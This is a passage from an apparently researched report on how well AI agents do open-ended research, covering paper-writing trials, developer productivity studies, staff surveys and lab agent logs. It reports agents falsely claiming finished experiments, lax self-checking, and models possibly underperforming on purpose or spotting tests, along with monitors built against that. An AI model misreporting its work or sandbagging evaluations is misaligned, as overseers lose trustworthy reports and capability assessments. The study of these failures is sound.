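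The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. Over fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. The agents usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, noted that each time the agent abandoned an idea, it fell back on a narrower and duller one.

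A researcher who runs out of ideas can go back and start again, but the agents did this only for small parts of the project. The TabPFN agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it settled on writing a paper about why the alarm couldn't work. It regularly used subagents for other jobs and could have given the question to one that had no information about the failed attempts.

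The agents also managed their resources poorly. Both spent less than half of their $3,000, although they could see the balance and had instructions to use it. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer rejected the paper again.

The fifth failure was instruction drift, in which an agent gradually stops following rules that it acknowledged at the start. The personas agent planned to compare three methods during about 42 hours of exploration, but it stopped after five hours because the first method had given some positive results. Both final papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a full review.

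These failures overlap, and Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents stuck to an early belief. In either case, much of the problem would not have shown up in a contained task. After every experiment in the NanoGPT speedrun, an agent can measure how far it is from the record, which always gives it a reason to continue and a way to choose between two approaches.

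AI reviews might eventually provide a similar signal for open-ended work. If AI reviewers could reliably tell good research from bad, a laboratory could train agents to earn better reviews. The shadow evaluations don't show whether they can, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

### How much two papers can show

Two papers are a very small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues chose questions that demand more creativity than much AI research does. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, which could have made them harsher. Africa said in a side comment that the agent's paper missed the point of the team's own work, which a blind reviewer could not have said.

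But several of the flaws don't depend on the reviewer's taste. The personas paper had no graphs of results in its main text. The TabPFN agent's best alarm was close to existing methods, and its score fell from 0.76 on artificial changes to 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The design may also have encouraged weak papers, because the agents had to hand in a paper and could not report that they had failed to answer the question. A researcher with no good result would often keep working or drop the project instead.

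The scaffold may also explain the agents' failures. The bug in OpenClaw forced Kirgis and colleagues to reset the TabPFN agent 14 times and the personas agent five times, and each reset erased part of the agent's memory. The agent with more resets got the lower grade, although both failed in similar ways. *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, includes an outside view that the system had too few guardrails and that a more restrictive scaffold would solve some of the problems.

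After their pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to redesign the scaffold, but the model made sweeping changes based on single cases and didn't fix the main problems. They also note that a similar setup with the older Claude Opus 4.6 had built and released an iPhone app by itself. OpenClaw could therefore support a long project when the goal was clearer.

Kirgis and colleagues tested the scaffold directly by repeating the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for a proper test of its best candidate. It found a real dataset in which the cases had changed over time or place, which the first agent had mostly avoided. But it made no novel contribution, and its own AI reviewer rejected its drafts. Experts graded only the two Opus papers, so the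 verdict on this run comes from the researchers themselves and from AI reviews.

The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures, but it doesn't show how the strongest models would do. Kirgis and colleagues left out Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Two members of the team, Kapoor and Narayanan, call the findings tentative in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) and plan to test more papers, newer models and better scaffolds. They also acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study, and they want people who disagree with them to help run future studies.

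### Newer models and a stricter standard

Kirgis and colleagues point to a similar study of the natural sciences by Ahmed and colleagues, in which experts compared papers written by AI systems with human originals. Because the originals were already public, the agents could have come across the answers. The experts also knew the questions less well, since they had not written the originals.

A larger trial in October avoided the first problem. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for unpublished ideas for following up on their own papers. This produced 15 projects in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and machine learning for science. Nine agents attempted each project with no time limit, and Lee and colleagues restarted an agent up to five times if it stopped before finishing.

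The scientists also set the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet, and an AI judge checked each paper against them. A paper passed only if it was honest, complete and successful on every condition. None of the 135 papers passed. The table shows five of the nine agents.

| Model | Honesty items passed | Research items passed | Papers passing every honesty item | Papers meeting at least 90% of the success conditions |
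|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 71% | 0 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

No paper met the standard, partly because it was so strict. If a paper had to pass 30 independent items and had a 95% chance of passing each, it would pass all 30 only 21% of the time. Almost every paper also lacked some required record, such as a plan saved before the tests began. Only 83 of the 135 papers missed the scientists' scientific targets. The newer models did much better than Opus 4.8, so the agents in the shadow evaluations are already a poor guide to the best ones available. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which is one reason for caution about its lead.

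The honesty results look worse than those in the shadow evaluations. Opus 4.8 falsely claimed to have completed some work in nine of its 15 papers. Lee and colleagues checked each paper against its code and logs, and counted discrepancies that may have been careless as well as deliberate ones. For example, Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of the program that launched the runs. It then used the same incomplete list to check its work and reported that all 41 runs were finished.

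Lee and colleagues inspected 64 runs from an earlier batch by hand. In 58, the agent was too lenient in checking its own work, and in 34 it noticed a shortfall but wrote it up instead of fixing it. GPT-5.6 Sol's typical run lasted only 2.9 hours, although there was no time limit. The failures to backtrack and to use the available time are therefore not limited to the two NeurIPS questions or to OpenClaw.

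### AI-written papers in peer review

Other developers have sent AI-written papers to reviewers who don't know how well the system usually performs. Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed in advance. Another company, Intology, reported that the main ACL conference on language research had accepted a paper by its system, Zochi. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

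These results show that AI systems can sometimes produce a paper that reviewers like, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Kirgis and colleagues point out that papers are cheap to generate and that developers don't have to disclose rejections. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer that submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

Peer review is also inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Reviewers usually have only a few hours for each paper, and NeurIPS doesn't expect them to verify every detail, so they might accept an AI-written paper that reports an experiment that never ran.

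Replacing human reviewers with AI brings other problems. Google's ScientistTwo writes papers that score higher than those accepted at leading conferences, but the reviewers were AI too (Torres, 2026, *The Hallway Track*, *No. 027*). In the shadow evaluations, one AI tool recommended accepting early drafts that the other tools and the human experts judged much more harshly. *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?* found that AI reviewers were inadequate when agents fabricated results or favoured negative findings. People who inspected the papers judged them all far below the standard of top conferences, mainly because the experiments weren't rigorous.

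The claims would be easier to check if developers released more than the finished paper. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

AI reviewers may do better when they can run the code themselves. In a twelve-week experiment, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed each other's work. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) describes the agents as reliable checkers when they ran the code, but says they had few new ideas.

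### When the idea is not the obstacle

The shadow evaluations suggest that agents can do the engineering but lack judgement. An earlier trial, *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), suggested the opposite. It used five tasks built from prominent papers published in 2025. Each task kept the paper's data, scoring program and older methods, but left out its new method. The agent had to devise a method that beat the older ones.

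An agent built on GPT-5 did this in one of 15 runs and completed only 26.5% of the smaller tasks in each project. In the successful run, it had to identify which parts of a series of measurements had most influenced a model's prediction. It beat the paper's own method on one metric, scoring 0.589 against 0.463, but fell short on another, scoring 0.525 against 0.602.

Garikaparthi and colleagues then told the agent the main idea behind each paper's method, which should have helped a lot if choosing the idea had been the main obstacle. The hint helped on one task, splitting up text about materials science, but the agent still did worse than the older methods. On another task, the agent understood the idea and planned to generate artificial experience for training a model, but its generator never produced any. It scored about 71, compared with 4,101 for the paper's method.

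The most likely reason for the difference from the shadow evaluations is that agents' engineering had improved. GPT-5 is an older model, and it had 12 hours and $10 for each initial run, compared with six days and $3,000 in the shadow evaluations. Once agents can reliably build and run experiments, their choice of experiments matters more. But the two trials used different questions and standards, so they can't show how much each ability improved.

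ResearchGym also found that agents' ideas lacked variety. In more than 20 runs on one task, every method followed the same basic recipe under a different name. A laboratory that ran many copies of such an agent would get fewer distinct ideas than it might expect from the number of copies.

### Requests from ongoing projects

Most researchers ask an agent for one step, look at the result and then ask for the next, rather than handing over a whole project at once. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contains 75 tasks of this kind, built from records of researchers working with agents on their own projects. Each task starts at a real request, such as repairing a failed experiment. The agent gets a summary of earlier decisions and the project's files as they were at that moment, including old versions and failed attempts. Lin and colleagues published the test in November, so it covers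 recent models.

GPT-6.1 Sol met every requirement in 66.2% of its attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 56.9%. The other five models each did so in less than 40% of theirs. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 92.7% of the individual checks on average, and in 47 of its 76 failed attempts it missed only one or two. All seven entrants are AI models, so the results don't show how often a human researcher would pass every check.

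Some of the missed checks mattered a great deal. One agent had to repair a program that trains a model on three-dimensional data. It got the training to run again, but it replaced a component that combines information from neighbouring points with one that treats each point separately, and kept the old name. A test that checked only whether training ran would have passed this repair, although the researcher would no longer have been studying the same method.

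Lin and colleagues measured how much such requirements affect scores. They first graded three models' finished work only on the requested output and general good practice, and all three passed about 69% of the time. When they added the checks that come from earlier decisions and existing files, the pass rates fell to between 28% and 40%. Because the work hadn't changed, this is unusually direct evidence that a test without a project's history can overstate how often an agent's work is usable. Such a test can also hide differences between models, since the three scored almost the same before the extra checks.

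Design and execution were among the three hardest stages of research for every model. Averaged over the seven models, the pass rates were 59% for design and 57% for execution, compared with 86% for preparing data and software. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because an agent had to pass every check for a stage. Tasks involving design had 6.5 design checks on average, while those involving data had 2.3 data checks. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each check would pass all the design checks 72% of the time and all the data checks 89% of the time. But the number of checks can't fully explain the differences between stages, because tasks had more checks for coding than for execution and agents still did better at coding.

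### From a paper to a frontier model

In these trials, agents had to make decisions that are usually made for them in contained tasks, such as what evidence would answer a question and when to abandon an approach. But people supplied the question in the shadow evaluations, the follow-up projects, ResearchGym and ARE-bench, so none of these trials tested whether an agent can find a question worth months of a laboratory's time, which is part of frontier research.

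The experiments were also small. The personas agent worked with models of up to 14 billion parameters and used three data-centre chips for its final large test. It didn't have to compete with other teams for a cluster or risk weeks of computing time on one decision. After the paper, researchers at a laboratory would still have to find out whether the method works in a much larger model, combine it with other teams' changes and watch for side effects.

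Conference standards can be stricter than a laboratory needs. Nguyen marked the TabPFN paper down for resembling earlier methods, but a laboratory could use an old method if it improved the next model, and it wouldn't have to meet a page limit. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving well-defined scores. Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to make fast progress on measurable goals such as efficiency but doubt that this alone would lead to broad self-improvement, a prediction the trials don't test.

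Agents in a laboratory would also have supervisors. The personas agent stopped exploring after five hours and then spent most of a week on a weak approach. A researcher who looked at its notes on the first evening could have told it to try the other two methods. The agents received low grades when nobody corrected their research decisions, so the grades don't show how much the same agents could have achieved with an hour of advice a day.

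## Trials and surveys of people working with AI

The agents in the open-ended trials mostly worked alone, but researchers at a laboratory use agents as assistants. If scores on contained tasks predict how useful a model will be to these researchers, they should work faster with AI as the scores rise. The most direct way to check is a randomized trial, which assigns AI access at random to people or tasks. These trials are slow and expensive, and models have often improved a great deal by the time the results come out. Companies have relied more on surveying their staff, even when deciding whether a model is dangerous.

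### The 2025 developer trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial, which METR ran in the first half of 2025 with 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

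Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI for that job. The 246 jobs took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or completed changes. Those counts can rise without anyone getting more done, because AI may write longer code and people may split one change into several. In METR's trial the developers defined the jobs before the coin flip, so the outcome could simply be time:

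change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The jobs took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the jobs with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure adjusts for this using the developers' forecasts.

The developers could have avoided the slowdown, since they were free to work without AI on any job, but they used it because they thought it helped. Before starting, they forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The outside experts whom Becker and colleagues asked were even further off, with 34 economists predicting savings of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

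The developers misjudged the effect of AI, but they were reasonably good at telling long jobs from short ones. Their forecasts for jobs with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. Several said that the AI didn't use unwritten knowledge about the project.

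Contained tests would not have predicted this result. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which developers with AI were 56% faster at writing a very basic web server that had to pass automatic checks. The two studies used different people and tools, so the kind of task can't explain the whole difference. But in the trial's own projects, agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change but left out documentation or important tests, which an automatic score can miss.

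Later agents had a similar problem. METR's *Notes*, published in March 2026, reported that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' solutions that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. METR added that the agents might do better with human feedback or more careful prompting.

The trial's implications for a frontier laboratory are less clear. Researchers there also know their code well, which seems to be one cause of the slowdown. But they also start many small new projects, where Becker and colleagues thought AI could help a lot. The models used in the trial are also now far out of date. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that a slowdown was believable at the time of the trial but much harder to believe only a few months later. The trial had shown such impressions to be unreliable, though the models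 had improved by then.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part, submitting more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned that they were an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
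|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Taken at face value, these results suggest that AI had gone from slowing people down to speeding them up slightly, although both of the newer intervals are also consistent with no change. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the people and tasks that would have shown it were missing from the data.

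Some developers refused to join METR's study because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

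For example, suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then reduces the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer keeps three of the five jobs that AI speeds up out of the trial, AI reduces the total for the remaining seven from 14 hours to 12, and the measured saving is only 14%.

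The time developers spent on each task had also become harder to measure. Some switched to another task while an agent worked and didn't know how many hours to report for each. Others left tasks unfinished when they had to do them by hand, and one developer finished none of these.

METR still concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but called its data very weak evidence of the size of the speed-up. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), starts from an overall speed-up of about 6% and finds a range of 5% to 25% depending on the jobs and developers. Adjusting for both kinds of selection gives about 20%. Its method deliberately favours high figures to test how much selection could matter, so 20% is not a best guess. It also can't measure the gains of people who never took part, who may be the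 most similar to an AI company's staff.

### Two models on one fixed task

METR listed several ways to avoid these problems, including giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud describe a November pilot of this design. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Nobody had to work without AI.

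Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

This figure measures uplift relative to an older model, so it isn't directly comparable with the developer trials, which compared AI with no AI. It also counts people's working time. A laboratory might save less calendar time, because the script still has to run each time someone measures its speed.

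Comparing the time taken to reach the same level is easy to understand, but when progress is slow, a modest error in the final level can change the estimated speed-up a great deal. Suppose the Fable 5 group's script is improving by two percentage points an hour around the time it catches up. If bad luck had left the Opus 4.6 group three points below its usual result, the fair crossing point would be an hour and a half later, at 5.9 hours, and the speed-up would be 1.4. If good luck had put that group three points too high, the fair crossing point would be 2.9 hours and the speed-up 2.8.

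The pilot is good evidence that a model with higher scores can also make people faster at the kind of work it scores well on. But the pilot used a contained task of a kind that RE-Bench includes, so the result doesn't show how much time a better model would save people in deciding what to work on.

An accidental experiment suggests the opposite. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and most of its users in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, went back to Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard, reports that the rate at which developers got changes merged into their projects barely moved. Five other model upgrades in 2026 also brought no reliable increase. Starting to use a coding agent made a much larger difference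 than moving to a better one.

These results don't contradict the pilot. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so these developers lost less model capability than the difference between the pilot's two groups. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days before the order, so people had little time to change how they worked. Merged changes are also a crude measure, for the reasons that led Becker and colleagues to avoid them. Still, someone usually has to review a change before merging it. By Amdahl's law, a faster first draft saves little total time if the review takes as long as before. That would explain how a model could nearly double people's speed on one script without changing how much work they merged.

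### How low scores rule out danger

AI companies have also used contained tests to show that a model can't automate research, a use that doesn't require measuring uplift. They argue that any AI able to do a laboratory's research could also do short, well-defined engineering tasks, so a model that fails those tasks can't do the research.

This argument requires much less external validity than a forecast does. The tasks don't have to resemble research closely, as long as an AI that could do the research would find them easy. Failing them is then evidence that a model can't do the research, but passing them all doesn't show that it can, since it might still be unable to choose a research question.

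Even a low score is convincing evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model performed as well as it could. A poor scaffold can hide an ability, and a model could also hold back on purpose. METR has said that capable models may moderate their performance, and it has improved its automated monitors for deliberate underperformance. In November 2026, METR researchers reported that recent models are getting better at telling tests of their abilities from tests of their behaviour, often by noticing that a setting looks fake. Noticing this makes it easier for a model to hold back, but doesn't mean that it will.

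The argument stops working when models pass the tests. In November 2025, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that its automated tests of AI research and development were close to saturation. It could still use them to compare one model with another, as it later did with Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Mythos 5. But a comparison can't show whether the stronger model is able to do frontier AI research, so the company needs another kind of evidence for its strongest model.

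METR (2026), an outside evaluator, relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on earlier trends for its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who tracks AI research and development. METR used its own tests, including an open-ended research task, as supporting evidence. METR said in its summary for Opus 5.5 that it was not trying to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

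### What Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic surveyed daily users of its models, who see the models work on large codebases and unclear problems that contained tests mostly leave out. These users should be among the first to notice if a model could replace a researcher.

Anthropic reported that heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 thought the model multiplied their productivity by a median factor of 2 and a mean factor above 3. A few very high answers can produce a gap like this. If nine people answer 2 and one answers 13, the median is 2 and the mean is 3.1.

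The surveys about Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, compared with 130 in a Slack poll about Claude Mythos (METR, 2026). Even if 19 randomly chosen employees all agreed that a model couldn't do their job, up to about 15% of all staff could disagree, at the 95% confidence level. Heavy users also aren't a random sample, since people who get the most from a model tend to use it most.

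A larger sample would not help if everyone made the same mistake. The developers in METR's first trial believed they were 1.25 times as fast with AI (1/0.80) but were 0.84 times as fast (1/1.19), so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their median answer of 2 would correspond to a true uplift of about 1.3.

There is no particular reason to expect the same error from Anthropic's staff, though. Fewer than half of the developers in the trial had used Cursor before, while Anthropic's staff had a better model and much more practice with AI agents. They may also have had a higher opinion of a product their own company makes.

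### METR's review of the February 2026 risk report

Anthropic again used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed that part of the report, with access to some non-public material, and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

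METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own findings that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and with fewer than 20 people surveyed, each answer accounted for more than five percentage points.

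METR's other objection would apply even to a perfect survey. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research, but METR thought AI could also contribute to the danger by greatly speeding up research before automating all of it. Staff could therefore be right that no model can replace them, even if the company's research is already moving much faster.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field of research. A company deciding whether to release a model can't wait for such evidence. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence.

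METR recommended larger surveys with better framing and more detailed answer choices, and other evidence that could give earlier warning. It also prepared an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. Staff surveys have remained part of the evidence since then, and METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace in the autumn used them alongside internal data and about 15 interviews, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

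### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, and asked about the value of their work as well as its speed. METR suspects that surveys like Anthropic's mostly measure speed, which usually makes the gain from AI look larger.

Speed-up and uplift in value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher's main work used to fill a 40-hour week and takes 32 hours with AI. The researcher spends the remaining eight hours on an interactive chart that would have taken 48 hours without AI. The researcher has then done 88 hours' worth of work in 40 hours, a speed-up of 2.2. But if the chart is worth only as much to the project as four hours of the main work, the week's output is worth 44 hours of the main work, an uplift of 1.1.

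The answers fit this pattern. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. In one version, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to match the value of their last month's work. In another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire instead.

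METR asked people how long they would need to match last month's work, and what fraction of its value they would have produced in one month. Someone who answers "two months" to the first question should answer "half" to the second, but the answers to the two questions did not match well.

Looking back a year later, people also estimated the value of their AI tools in March 2025 at about 1.3 times. This is close to the 1.25 times speedup that developers in METR's first trial believed they were getting at around the same time, when they were actually working more slowly. The two groups answered different questions about different work, but the comparison suggests that people's estimates can agree and still be wrong.

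METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. It could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two more described abilities that METR doubted current agents had. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this increased the quantity of work more than its value. The other two gave too little detail to judge.

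METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made their answers more accurate or just more cautious, and AI may also help less with their work. The sample as a whole is also biased, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed cold took part.

METR suggests that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers to estimate how much other employees gain from AI, instead of asking employees about themselves. In the survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, but nobody had to pay. To test how much people value the tools, METR proposes asking the question again and then, with some probability, taking their access away for a month. This would probably be expensive for a company to try with its own researchers, since many developers had already refused to do half of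 their work without AI for $50 an hour.

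## Records of agents' work inside AI laboratories

Surveys depend on people judging how much AI helps them, but AI companies can also examine the logs of their own agents' work, which contain the researcher's request, the agent's actions and any corrections. OpenAI published analyses of its agents' work in September and November 2026, and Google released internal task data with its Gemini 4 Argon model in October. At both companies, agents were reliable only on much shorter tasks than one would expect from their benchmark scores. Part of the gap arises because companies and test designers measure success differently.

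### How OpenAI graded its agents

For its September report, OpenAI looked at tasks that its researchers had given to coding agents between January and July. It used an AI agent to classify whether each task had succeeded. It also grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed, so a task could easily end up in the wrong group.

OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on its graph based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It counted everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the data cover a good deal of work besides research in the narrow sense.

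Success rates generally rose over the period, but the agents needed a lot of help. Someone intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

In November, OpenAI updated its method and reported how often agents succeeded without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Estimated human time | Unaided success, March | Unaided success, October |
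|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates could be consistent with OpenAI's announcement in September that it had built an automated research intern. OpenAI defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that needs two corrections during a task could meet this definition, although the task would not count as an unaided success.

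If people still intervened in half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, the agents would have succeeded on 70% of these tasks with or without help, twice the unaided rate. This estimate is rough because the two reports used different methods, but it shows how much the success rate depends on whether it includes tasks completed with help.

News coverage sometimes counted tasks that agents could complete with help as failures. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, wrote that agents fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks. OpenAI had estimated that agents succeed on 25% without intervention, and some of the other 75% would have succeeded with help.

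### Success by kind of work

The 25% rate was for writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models and delivers their answers to users. The rate for monitoring training runs was 79%. Both figures cover 1 August to 18 October.

Agents at OpenAI monitored other people's training runs much more reliably than they wrote serving code. Contained tests gave no reason to expect this. They mostly require agents to write code, and agents do it well. In the model-development tasks that Li and colleagues studied, agents' changes nearly always ran and gave correct results. Few tests require an agent to monitor someone else's training run.

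The code in the two settings is very different, however. A training script for a test can be a few hundred lines long and needs to work only once, whereas serving code has to fit into a large system, run fast and keep working for millions of users. Monitoring a run may only require an agent to notice and report a jump in the error. The monitoring tasks may also have been shorter, which would explain part of the difference.

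### Which tasks researchers delegate

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise in success rates does not measure improvements in the models alone. Such changes could have a very large effect.

For example, suppose agents' success rates stay at 60% on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones. If 26% of the tasks researchers delegate are easy, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn which tasks agents can handle, and 72% of the tasks they delegate are easy, the overall rate rises to 46%. These overall rates match OpenAI's figures for March and October, but in this example the increase comes entirely from the choice of tasks.

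Researchers could also have started giving agents harder tasks. Suppose agents' success rate rises from 30% to 70% on easy tasks and from 5% to 30% on hard ones, while the share of hard tasks grows from 25% to 60%. The overall rate then rises from 24% to 46%. With the original mix of tasks, it would have reached 60%, so the published figures would understate the improvement.

There is some evidence that people are giving agents more ambitious tasks. OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who had requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. But OpenAI's success rates compare tasks of similar length, and the rise in longer requests doesn't show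 whether tasks of a given length became harder.

A contained test avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks. A laboratory could do something similar by saving a sample of old requests, with the project files as they were at the time, and running each new model on them. Lin and colleagues built ARE-bench in much the same way from other researchers' projects. The sample would slowly become less typical of the laboratory's current work, but it would distinguish improvements in the models from improvements in how people delegate to them.

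### Running time and planning

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or 24.8 agent-hours for every eight hours of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure measures running time, including that of subagents that other agents launch. Some of those hours may produce nothing useful, although Fortune (2026) described the figure as more than three days of research output for each day that the human researchers work.

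Agents' running time continued to grow, averaging 5.7 agent-workdays a day per researcher in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). More than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents working at once. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. OpenAI said the rise in spending could reflect more expensive models and changes in how they work, as well as more activity.

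OpenAI also sorted the agents' output from January to August into Epoch AI's six phases of AI research. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. Every kind of output grew over the following months, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of the total.

The low share of planning in agents' output fits OpenAI's account that people still chose what to work on, but it is weak evidence that agents can't plan. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce, and planning takes few of them. If an agent wrote 500 tokens recommending that a team drop an experiment and 200,000 tokens of code for the next one, planning would make up about 0.25% of its output, even if the recommendation mattered more than the code. The low share could also mean that researchers prefer to make these decisions themselves.

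The number of experiments is a closer measure of research progress than tokens or running time. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The increase coincided with wider use of Codex, but OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the agents.

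### Google's data and Naam's comparison

Google's safety and security report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but it found that some components were becoming automated, with humans still involved. Both can be true because, by Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole can get.

Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon includes data on how agents perform on real tasks inside the company. In the comparison mentioned earlier, Naam used these data and OpenAI's, and found that the 80% horizons implied by benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

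Naam made another comparison that gives the lengths behind these ratios. On 1 September 2026, the best models' benchmark scores implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives the internal horizons:

OpenAI: 26.7 hours / 133 ≈ 0.20 hours, or 12 minutes

Google: 26.7 hours / 177 ≈ 0.15 hours, or 9 minutes

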